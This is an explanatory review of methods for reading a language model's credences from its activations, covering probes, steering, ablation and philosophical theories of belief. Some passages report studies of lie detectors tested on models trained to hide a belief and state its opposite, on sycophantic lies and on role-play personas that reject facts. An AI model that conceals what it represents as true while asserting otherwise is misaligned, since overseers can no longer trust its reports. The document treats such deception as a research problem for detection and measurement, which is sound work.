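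To see whether stability predicts behaviour, they paired beliefs of nearly equal probability and different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced". In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the probability of the model's first answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. It was entirely below zero in one and included zero in 24.

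Dies and colleagues also estimated the credence in P given x with a probe on "x and P" that predicts the verdicts on both statements together. The two methods ranked each model's beliefs similarly, with median rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.81. But the alternative pushed most stability scores close to 1, so the absolute values differed a great deal. Reversing the order to "P and x" also changed the estimates, although the two sentences mean the same thing. This change may come partly from training, because the reversed order used a newly trained probe.

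Dies and colleagues also repeated the analysis with two other probe families. A support vector machine broadly reproduced the main results, including the distances from coherence. A mass-mean probe usually lay further from coherence, and its stability scores distinguished the domains less clearly. They explain that mass-mean probes are poorly suited to dividing probability among three verdicts. However, they selected the layer separately for each family, using the one where its probabilities best fitted the calibration statements, so comparing families also means comparing layers. For statements about cities in Llama-3.1-70B, the selected layer was 34 of 80 for the main probe, 36 for the mass-mean probe and 76 for the support vector machine.

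The rank correlations concern stability scores from two ways of estimating conditional credences, so they don't show that the probe families rank individual statements by credence in the same order. Dies and colleagues describe their probabilities as estimates of support "rather than direct observations of a uniquely defined latent credence distribution".

### Many coherent readouts

Many different credences can be perfectly coherent across every combination of a set of statements. Let A be "The city of Paris is in France" and B be "The city of Dortmund is in Germany". There are four possibilities, depending on which of the two are true. Any four non-negative numbers that sum to 1, one for each possibility, determine a coherent credence in every sentence built from A and B.

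| | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Only A true | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Only B true | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Neither true | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| **Credence in A** | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Credence in B** | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Credence in "A or B"** | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| **Credence in "not A"** | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

All three readouts are coherent, although the third assigns nearly full credence to both cities being somewhere else. Adding logically independent statements doesn't narrow the choice, because any credences between 0 and 1 in those statements can belong to a coherent set. One can treat the statements as independent events and multiply their probabilities. Coherence limits the credence in "A or B" given the credences in A and B, but not the credences in A and B themselves. Statements with related meanings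 add some limits, since Paris can't be in both France and Spain, but they still leave a large range of possible credences.

Requiring accuracy as well removes the second and third readouts but doesn't settle the credence in contested statements, where it matters most. Two readouts could both give 0.95 to every true statement about cities and 0.05 to every false one, while one gives 0.2 and the other 0.8 to "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Both can be coherent, and they are equally accurate on any test that uses settled statements. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue, in discussing CCS, that many structures besides belief satisfy coherence. One such structure is truth in some other possible world, which obeys every rule of logic but doesn't show what is true in the actual world.

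### Uniformity across subjects

The uniformity requirement would help with the disputed statements. If one direction and one scale work for cities, numbers, medicine and history, researchers have some reason to trust them on economics. Herrmann and Levinstein are strict about uniformity. If a model stores truth along the same line for two subjects but with the sign reversed in one, they count two decoding schemes. This standard rules out a probe that learned only cues specific to cities, as well as the early-layer probes that rank negated facts backwards.

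Marks and Tegmark found that affirmative and negated statements about cities can have different truth directions, which Herrmann and Levinstein considered weak evidence against uniformity. Later results are mixed. Ying and colleagues' best probe failed on sycophantic lies, but a probe they trained on all their datasets together did not.

A probe trained on several subjects at once can classify them all accurately even if the model has no uniform representation of truth. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction for cities and a perpendicular one for arithmetic, so that statements about cities have activations (±1, 0) and equations have activations (0, ±1). A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both kinds perfectly, but a probe trained only on cities, with weights (1, 0), assigns every equation a credence of 0.5. Testing on a subject absent from training is therefore a better check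 for a uniform representation than measuring accuracy on a mixture.

The same example shows how many readouts uniformity can leave. Every probe with two positive weights separates true from false in both subjects, but their credences differ:

| Weights | True statement about a city | True equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| (1, 3) | 0.73 | 0.95 |

One of these probes assigns the model higher confidence on geography than on arithmetic, and another does the reverse. Calibrating the probes separately for each subject would remove this disagreement, but the decoding scheme would then vary between subjects.

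Lie detectors give a harder test of generality, because a model can say something different from what it represents as true. They predict whether a reply is honest, which differs slightly from judging a plain statement. *Did you lie?* tested four detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite, and verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie, but they all did much worse on these 13 models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in that text.

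Role-play causes similar trouble. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 human-reviewed replies they had collected from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. This comparison is stricter because a probe that only detects role-play can't tell the two kinds of answer apart. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts.

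Herrmann and Levinstein allow a more flexible form of uniformity. If researchers had a theory of where a model stores its judgement on each kind of statement, for example at later layers for more complex sentences, reading different statements at different layers could still count as one scheme. The researchers would have to use the theory to choose the layers in advance. If they instead pick the layer for each kind of statement after seeing which works best, they can make almost any collection of probes look uniform.

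The requirements can also conflict. In Schouten and colleagues' experiments, the layer with the lowest consistency errors wasn't the most accurate one. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements come in degrees, so the choice between such layers depends on how much accuracy someone would give up for coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein don't specify.

### Averaging instead of choosing

Researchers can also avoid choosing and average several readouts. If each readout equals the model's credence plus random error, the errors partly cancel. Let v be the variance of each readout's error, n the number of readouts and ρ the correlation between any two errors. The variance of the average's error is then

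v × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging 32 layers would cut the variance to about 3% of v. With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for neighbouring layers, the variance falls only to 81% of v. Averaging doesn't reduce any error that all the readouts share, such as one caused by a confounded training set. The gains can still be worthwhile, as they were when Guo and colleagues averaged over layers, but their result measures how well the average predicts truth. Like a single probe, the most accurate average could predict truth better than the model's own credences do.

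Averaging readouts requires further choices, such as whether to average probabilities or scores. If one readout gives a statement 0.50 and another gives 0.99, the average probability is 0.75, but averaging the scores and then applying the sigmoid gives 0.91. Averaging scores can also break coherence. If a town must be in France, Belgium or Switzerland, the resulting probabilities for the three countries may not sum to 1, even when each readout's do.

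| | France | Belgium | Switzerland | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readout | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Second readout | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average of scores | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Averaging the probabilities of coherent readouts always gives a coherent result, but the average can make two statements dependent when every readout treats them as independent. Let A be a statement about a city and B an unrelated statement about a drug. One readout gives 0.9 to each and 0.81 to both being true. Another gives 0.1 to each and 0.01 to both, so A and B are independent in each readout. The averages are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.41 for both, so learning that B is true would raise the credence in A from 0.5 to 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Neither readout supports that inference, so the average can't be the model's credence if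 one of the readouts is.

The result also depends on which readouts go into the average. Ten probes from neighbouring layers count ten times, even if their readings are nearly the same. If the readouts measure different things, their average may not measure anything. Suppose a truth probe gives the statement about the luminiferous aether 0.05 and a probe for Darwin's opinion gives it 0.95. The average of 0.5 would suggest that the model is uncertain, although its activations clearly encode both that the statement is false and that Darwin believed it.

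## Choosing the readout that the model itself uses

A probe can be accurate and coherent and still report something that plays no part in what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use excludes such probes. It also suggests another rule for choosing a readout, which is to pick the one that tracks the quantity the model acts on. The argument has four steps:

1. A belief guides what its holder does. Herrmann and Levinstein take this from decision theory and from the everyday idea of belief.
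2. If a model has a credence in a statement, some quantity in its activations must carry that credence to the later computations that produce the output.
3. Changing that quantity changes the output as a change of mind would. Changing a quantity that only correlates with truth does not.
4. Researchers can therefore find the credence by changing activations and watching the output.

Language models are well suited to such experiments because researchers can alter any number in any activation, and because a model starts every run in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts.

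The rule gives the right result in the popular sayings example, where the most accurate probe relied on a feature that did not affect the model's credence. Changing that feature would change the probe's output but not the model's answers, so the rule selects the less accurate probe, which reads the credence.

Step 4 is the weak one because a model's output also depends on the prompt's language and tone and on any instruction to lie. A quantity can therefore affect the output without being a credence, and researchers need other evidence that it concerns truth.

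### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to an activation h, giving h + αv, and the remaining layers run on the result. It tests whether moving the activation along v is enough to change the output. Ablation removes the activation's component along v. If v has length 1, h becomes h − (v·h)v, which sets the score v·h to 0 and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Ablation tests whether the output depends on the activation's component along v.

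Steering and removal tests can give different results. If a model stores the same information in two places, steering one copy may change the answer, while removing that copy may change nothing because the other remains.

Ablation can also remove too little. In the toy example with the formal wording, some of the truth signal lay at right angles to the probe's direction, so removing that direction would leave that part in place. The model may therefore still use truth even if removing a probe's direction has little effect.

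### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether the model labels a statement true. They gave a Llama model a prompt containing labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run. Three groups pushed the answer towards "TRUE". One was over the city's name, and another was at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the answer. The third was over the statement's last word and full stop, and Marks and Tegmark interpreted this group as storing the statement's truth.

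They then shifted the third group along probe directions while the model judged Spanish–English translations. They set the length of each shift so that, according to the probe, it turned the average false training statement into the average true one. To measure the effect, they used the average margin P(TRUE) − P(FALSE):

effect = (margin for false statements after the shift − margin before) / (margin for true statements − margin for false ones before the shift).

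Suppose the margin is −0.60 for false statements and 0.80 for true ones, and adding the shift raises the margin for false statements to 0.48. The effect is this increase divided by the original gap between true and false statements, or 1.08 / 1.40 = 0.77. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. A mirrored measure gives the effect of subtracting the shift for true statements.

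| Training text | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
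| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean directions changed the answers far more than the logistic regression directions did, although the probes classified the translations about equally well. Logistic regression also had the smallest effect in Schouten and colleagues' later intervention on premises. If the model uses one of these directions, the mass-mean direction seems the better candidate.

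However, the comparison favours mass-mean by giving it the largest shift. Its shift is the whole difference between the average true and average false activations, while any other probe's shift is only the part of that difference that lies along the probe's direction. A probe whose direction is 60 degrees from mass-mean's gets a shift half as long. Some of logistic regression's weakness may therefore come from smaller shifts.

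The advantage also shrinks in the larger model, where every probe trained on true and false statements, including those trained on number comparisons, had a true-to-false effect between 0.89 and 1.03. The test hardly separates the candidates in that direction and separates them only modestly in the false-to-true direction.

The last two rows show a problem with step 4, since a direction can evidently change a verdict on truth without being a good measure of truth. The probes in these rows were trained on nonfactual text that ended in either a very probable or a fairly improbable token. They did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability are negatively correlated, yet the mass-mean version had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this effect arises because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translation statements (0.95).

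The most accurate probe and the probe with the largest causal effect can also come from different training sets. Adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements improved accuracy but cut the mass-mean probe's false-to-true effect in the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

### Removing the parts of a truth direction

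Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements incorrectly, used t_G as their probe at layer 20, and examined which parts of this direction affect the model's answers. They ranked the features of their sparse autoencoder by how much each feature's direction contributes to the probe's score, and separately by how strongly a small change in the feature affects the model's margin between "True" and "False".

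The rankings overlapped only slightly. Of the probe's top 100 features, 12 were also among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive, and the share was similar for the top 16, 50 and 200. Still, chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one feature in the top 100, so the rankings are related.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed different parts of the activation and counted how often the answer changed between "True" and "False".

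| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The probe's own top 16 features | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The truth direction affects the answers, and a few features account for much of its effect. But the features that contribute most to the probe's weights differ from those that most affect the answers. In a companion comparison, removing the probe's top 16 features moved the probe's score about three times as much as removing the 16 shared features, but changed half as many answers.

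Part of the mismatch comes from ranking features by weight alone, since a heavily weighted feature that is rarely active contributes little. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing those features changed 17.6% of the answers. So the probe does contain information about what the model uses, but its weights alone aren't enough to identify it.

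The changed answers are hard to interpret as changes in credence. In a test on 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before any intervention. Removing the 16 shared features switched 86 of these answers to "False", but only 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of evidence for "True" that the features had supplied. The same pattern would appear if the features encoded a tendency to answer "True" regardless of the statement.

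Tiwari and colleagues also acknowledge that their main results come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. Because they left out logistic regression, the experiment doesn't show which of several probes best matches what the model uses.

Ranking directions by their effect on an answer has a more general problem. For small changes, the direction with the largest effect per unit of length is the gradient of the answer's margin, the direction in which the margin rises fastest. A probe along that direction measures which answer the model is about to give. When the model follows an instruction to lie, its answer should no longer match its credence, and choosing the direction with the largest effect would pick out the answer.

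### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if researchers agree on which output matters, several vectors may change it equally. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, produces the same outputs for every prompt and every steering strength. Their proof uses the approximation

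o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Here o is the list of scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, and J is the matrix of how fast each score changes with each number in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors share the effect of v.

Venkatesh and Kurapath give an example in which an activation has three numbers and the output ignores the third. Adding (1, 0.5, 0) to the activation therefore has the same effect on the output as adding (1, 0.5, 4), although the two vectors are about 74 degrees apart. Used as probe weights, they give the activation (0.4, 0.2, −0.5) scores of 0.5 and −1.5, which the sigmoid converts to 0.62 and 0.18.

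The proof assumes that the model's computation is smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts vary enough to bring out the trait in question, and that steering has some effect. It also assumes that J maps at least one direction exactly to zero, which isn't guaranteed. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than the activation has dimensions, so it might not map any direction to zero.

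To support this condition, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations vary appreciably across 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But the output may still depend on directions in which activations vary little, and they acknowledge that they didn't check this. Also, if each prompt supplied one activation, 200 prompts could show variation in at most 199 directions.

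J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ must have no effect for any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that adding prompts won't help if they all probe the same part of the output. More varied prompts may not meet that condition, and could rule out some of the alternatives.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering on five traits, including truthfulness. They extracted a vector for each trait as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, then compared text steered with that vector to text steered after adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1. Separate classifiers scored the text, and the average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. In a further test on prompts like those used for extraction, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to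 noisy classifiers.

A vector of length 1 may be a small addition to a much longer steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore also added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector itself and measured how far the next-token scores moved. These are the distances for truthfulness:

| Change | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, compared with no steering | 113 | 206 |
| Adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector | 118 | 121 |
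| Replacing the steering vector with a random one | 166 | 227 |

If the output ignored the perpendicular vectors, the second row would be close to 0. In Qwen, adding one changed the scores slightly more than steering itself did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the second row is smaller than the third, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73 across traits and models. But replacing a vector with a random perpendicular one of equal length moves the activations √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one does. A model equally sensitive to all directions would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71, and all five Qwen ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73.

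The experiments therefore show that text classifiers may fail to detect large changes in the output scores, but not that the scores stay the same. The formal result still holds for any direction that has no effect on the output.

The problem is also less serious than it looks for choosing a readout. In the three-number example, the rule of use excludes the weights (1, 0.5, 4), because changing the third number changes that probe's reading without affecting the output. More generally, researchers could change each number of an activation slightly and record the effect on one output score. For one prompt, these effects determine a unique direction along which the later layers read the activation. They don't determine which vector the model writes when it represents truth. Each output score can also have its own reading direction, so researchers must still decide which one, if any, reflects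 the credence.

Extra assumptions could restore a unique steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention independence, sparsity and invariance but test none of them. Independence would require truth to vary independently of the model's other features. Assuming sparsity means preferring vectors with few active components, which selects (1, 0.5, 0) in the example. Invariance keeps only what works the same way across settings.

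Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues warn in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* that sparse autoencoders may not be identifiable without further assumptions. The shared features that Tiwari and colleagues found could therefore depend on the autoencoder they used.

Average effects can also hide large differences between cases. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. A direction that works on average may therefore be the wrong one for reading the model's credence in a particular statement.

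### From a direction to a number

Even if interventions singled out one direction, and everyone agreed it carried the model's credence, they would show that a higher score along it makes the model treat a statement as more likely to be true, but not which score corresponds to a credence of 0.7. The table shows the same scores under three scalings.

| Scaling | Score −1 | Score 0 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
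| σ(0.85s) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| σ(2s) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| σ(0.85s + 0.85) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Adding 1 to the score, or removing the direction, has the same effect on the model whichever row a researcher writes down. Marks and Tegmark's measure doesn't distinguish the rows either. It compares false statements with true ones, and an effect of 1 means only that the answers match, whether the model's credence in the true statements is 0.8 or 0.99.

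Researchers could use the model's answer probability to fix the scale, so that the score at which the model answers "True" 70% of the time is read as 0.7. But someone with a credence of 0.7 who has to answer "true" or "false" should say "true" every time, so the answer probability needn't equal the credence. The answer probability also depends on the prompt. If the probability of "True" is σ(2s) under one prompt and σ(0.5s + 1) under another, a statement with a score of s = −1 gets 0.12 from the first and 0.62 from the second. Even the midpoint of the scale is uncertain. When Marks and Tegmark used the model's own answers as a baseline, they moved the cut-off so that half the statements counted as true, and this raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

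Bets are a better candidate in theory, because a bet puts a statement on the same scale as a known chance. An experimenter can offer a choice between a prize if a statement is true and the same prize with probability q. If the model has no preference when q is 0.7, its credence is 0.7. The first row of the table fits if this balance point is 0.7 for statements with a score of 1 and 0.5 for statements with a score of 0. Researchers can then test that row by steering, since raising the score from 1 to 2 should move the balance point from 0.7 to 0.85. If the balance point doesn't change, the model's choices between bets don't depend on this score.

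Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can measure a language model's credences. A model can't receive the payment, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. Its choices might imitate how people in its training text talk about gambles. A successful steering test would partly answer this worry by showing that the direction influences the choices, but it wouldn't show that the model wants the prize.

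The rules of probability can fix the scale without using any output. Suppose that negating a statement always reverses the sign of its score, so that p = σ(As) with no added constant. Take two independent statements that both score 1. If A is 0.85, each has a credence of 0.70, and their conjunction should have a credence of 0.49, which corresponds to a score of about −0.04. If A is 2, each has a credence of 0.88, and their conjunction should have a credence of 0.78 and a score of about 0.62. The conjunction's score, read from the model's activations, would then determine A. This works only if many different conjunctions give the same A, and a model that stores only whether a conjunction is true or false would fail that test.

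Whether the number is still read from activations depends on how the scale is set. If conjunctions set the scale, the number comes only from activations and the rules of probability. If answers or bets set it, activations determine only the order of the statements, and behaviour determines the numbers. The probe then adds little beyond the behaviour for statements on which the model answers or bets sincerely. It would be more useful where the model is lying or where nobody has asked it. A researcher could set the scale on sincere bets and apply it to those cases, but this works only if the same score means the same credence in both situations. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, the chat template moved the scores of true and false statements alike, so a scale set in one format can be wrong in another.

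## Whether the model has one credence to find

Tests of accuracy, coherence, generality and causal use each rule out some readouts but leave several others. The tests may be too weak to identify the model's credence, or the model may have no single credence to identify.

### Four answers

The simplest answer is that the model has one precise credence in each statement, and every readout measures it with some error. *Are language models rational?* comes closest to this view. It defines a model's credence by how the model would answer the question "Is it the case that p?". The credence is A / (A + D), where A is the total probability of all the ways to assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and D is the total probability of all the ways to dissent. Counting only "yes" and "no" approximates what the paper calls the "true credence". The definition doesn't cover models that lie. The paper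 also argues that a model trained only to continue text has no beliefs, because its internal states need only help predict text, whether or not they are true. Training the model for truthfulness or connecting it to a camera could change this.

A model could instead have several belief-like states. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a model that tracks truth piecemeal, which would have beliefs in some sense but no single internal representation of belief. The state could also depend on the context. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity unless they gave it convincing evidence to the contrary or used prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first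 prompt changed what the model believed about itself. A model whose belief changes with the context still has only one belief at a time. More radically, a model could have two conflicting states during the same run, for example at different layers.

Philosophers have also proposed that people can have imprecise credences. A person with an imprecise credence has a set of probabilities for a statement, such as everything from 0.3 to 0.7, and doesn't favour any one of them. Joyce (2010), in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making*, argues that sparse or unspecific evidence calls for such a state. Dies and colleagues' caution about a uniquely defined credence would be consistent with a model having either an imprecise credence or no credence at all.

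If the model has no credence, a number read from its activations is only an observer's summary. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system's training goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it, so a language model trained only to predict sequences may still know things. Evolution, for example, favoured people who left more descendants, and as a by-product people track the truth in at least some domains.

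The four answers predict different patterns of agreement between probes. Suppose researchers use two good probes at each of two layers to read a credence in one disputed statement. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the model has | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Effect of better probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credence of 0.6 | 0.52, 0.66 | 0.57, 0.63 | All four readings approach 0.6 |
| Two states | 0.31, 0.26 | 0.79, 0.84 | Each pair converges, but the gap between layers remains |
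| An imprecise credence from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.41 | Readings stay spread out within the range |
| No credence | 0.12, 0.74 | 0.91, 0.33 | Readings keep following the choice of training statements and labels |

Settled statements can't show which of these answers is right. Good readouts should all give the Paris sentence a value near 1, whether the model has one credence in it, several states that agree, or a very narrow range. Probes trained to separate true from false statements would agree on it even if the model had no credence at all. Agreement on disputed statements would be better evidence, but only among probes trained on different statements, because probes that share a training set can converge on the same wrong property. This weakens the evidence from Schouten and colleagues' larger Llama model, where three probes with nearly equal average readings were all trained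 on the same statements.

### What researchers claim when they attribute a credence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims, one of which is that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. They reject two looser readings. They argue that the phrase can't be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in statements about the world, such as a statement about who directed a film. They also argue that it isn't shorthand for a useful, calibrated number, because many of these researchers want models to be honest about their internal states, and some explicitly distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a calibrated person. If researchers mean these attributions literally and models have no credences, all the attributions are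 false.

Their second claim is that models may plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credence" in the mentalist sense, meaning a real mental state that, together with desires, causes behaviour. A behaviourist would treat it as a formal summary of an agent's choices. The best case for credences is that they might explain what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment by text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might instead be using statistical patterns in language.

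Keeling and Street treat the success of truth probes as some evidence that models have credences, because it shows that activations carry information about truth. But a probe would also succeed if the strength of the model's desires about the statements correlated with truth. Even if the state the probe detects is a belief, it may not come in degrees. Suppose a model tags each statement as either true or false, and the tag is noisy. A calibrated probe might still return 0.7 for some activation, because 70% of the statements with similar activations are true. The 0.7 would describe the noise in the tag, and the model would have no state of being 70% confident.

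The third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. Keeling and Street examine three methods, the simplest of which is to ask the model how confident it is. But the model samples its reply from a probability distribution, so "75%" is only one of several answers it could have given.

Another method is to ask the same question many times. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, its credence would be about 0.95. But the share depends on the temperature T, a setting that the user chooses. The model gives each possible token k a score x_k, and the probability of that token is

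p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ e^(x_i / T).

If only two answers are possible, with scores of 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.73 at temperature T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. The user can also limit sampling to the most probable tokens, which makes the answers less varied. Keeling and Street suggest avoiding these effects by sampling from the full distribution at T = 1, which isn't an arbitrary choice because models are usually trained at that temperature. But they still see no account of why the frequency of an answer should reveal a credence.

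The remaining method reads the credence off the output probabilities, which requires a rule connecting tokens to propositions. Suppose a model responds to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" with these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| Sure | 0.10 |
| No | 0.15 |
| Probably | 0.15 |
| Unrelated words | 0.10 |

If a model answers "Yes" to a claim with probability 0.50, taking that as its credence ignores "Sure", which means the same. Adding "Sure" gives 0.60, but then the credences in the claim and its negation sum to only 0.75. *Are language models rational?* defines credence by dividing by that sum, which gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Keeling and Street object that this leaves out "Probably", which expresses an attitude as legitimate as "Yes". There is no obvious way to combine a 15% chance of "Probably" with a 50% chance of "Yes".

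*Are language models rational?* gives a reason to leave words like "I'm certain" out of the definition of credence. A rational speaker says them only when their credence is high, and researchers may want to test whether a model does the same. A definition that counted those words would assume part of the answer. The reason is fair, but it doesn't address rewording. Models can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so any definition based on those probabilities has to favour one wording.

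Keeling and Street set probes aside in this part of their argument. Probes avoid the randomness of sampling, but most of the other problems with sampling have a counterpart in probes. Multiplying a probe's weights by 1/T has the same effect on the output as dividing the token scores by T, and the probe's template corresponds to the question's wording. Probes are worse off in one respect, because the model's training singles out T = 1 but doesn't single out a length for the probe's weights.

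### Credences from preferences

Philosophers and economists faced a similar problem with people, whose credences cannot be observed directly either. One solution was to derive credences from preferences, for example by finding what known chance of a prize a person values as much as a bet that wins the same prize if it rains.

A representation theorem generalises this idea, and the best-known example is Savage's theorem of 1954. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then there is exactly one probability function p, and one utility function u apart from the choice of its unit and zero point, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, Σ p × u.

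The uniqueness depends on the rule for combining p and u. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. His example replaces p with

b = 9p + 1,

which runs from 1 to 10, and ranks options by Σ (b − 1) × u. Since b − 1 = 9p, this is always nine times the expected utility, so the ranking stays the same.

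Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and must choose between a sure 60 and a bet that is worth 100 if it rains and 0 otherwise. By the ordinary expected utility rule, the bet is worth 70 and the sure gain 60. In Zynda's version, the person's degrees of belief are 7.3 for rain and 3.7 for no rain, and the options are worth 630 and 540. The person takes the bet under both descriptions, but Zynda's degrees of belief sum to 11, so they aren't probabilities. A theorem about preferences therefore shows that a person can be described as having probabilities, but not that they have them.

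Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make a similar point with a bank machine, which someone could describe as a tireless human teller although it isn't one. They also imagine a blow to the head that gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves Holmes's preferences unchanged. Holmes now thinks that a certain action would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him the credences he had before the blow.

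Someone who wants to define credences by the theorem must rule such cases out, and Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma about how. If the claim that people's credences match the theorem's p is empirical, it is unjustified, because people often act against what they know to be best and their beliefs interact with fear, anger and memory. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. If the claim isn't empirical, the resulting notion of credence is uninteresting. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat credence as a theoretical notion that grew out of the everyday idea of confidence, and to let psychology work out what it is, or whether it is viable.

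Eriksson and Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, also reject definitions by bets or preferences. They describe a Zen monk who has credences but is indifferent between all outcomes. A theorem that derives credences from preferences can't recover his, even if he is quite sure that it is raining. They propose treating degree of belief as a primitive concept, understood through its role in our theories rather than defined in other terms. A language model might likewise encode how likely things are in its activations but have no preferences that would reveal this.

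Realists, who hold that a credence is a real state of the person, have two main replies to Zynda. They can argue that the probabilistic description is better for other reasons, such as simplicity, or that p and b describe the same state in different notation. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that realists have to say whether such descriptions are different psychological models or mere notational variants, because otherwise it is unclear what the probabilistic description means. Realists also don't have to believe that the brain stores a number. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) explains degrees of belief by a person's dispositions to form mental representations and to take attitudes towards them.

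For interpretivists, by contrast, having a credence just means that the best overall interpretation of a person's behaviour assigns it. If p and b explain the behaviour equally well, there is no further fact about which is correct.

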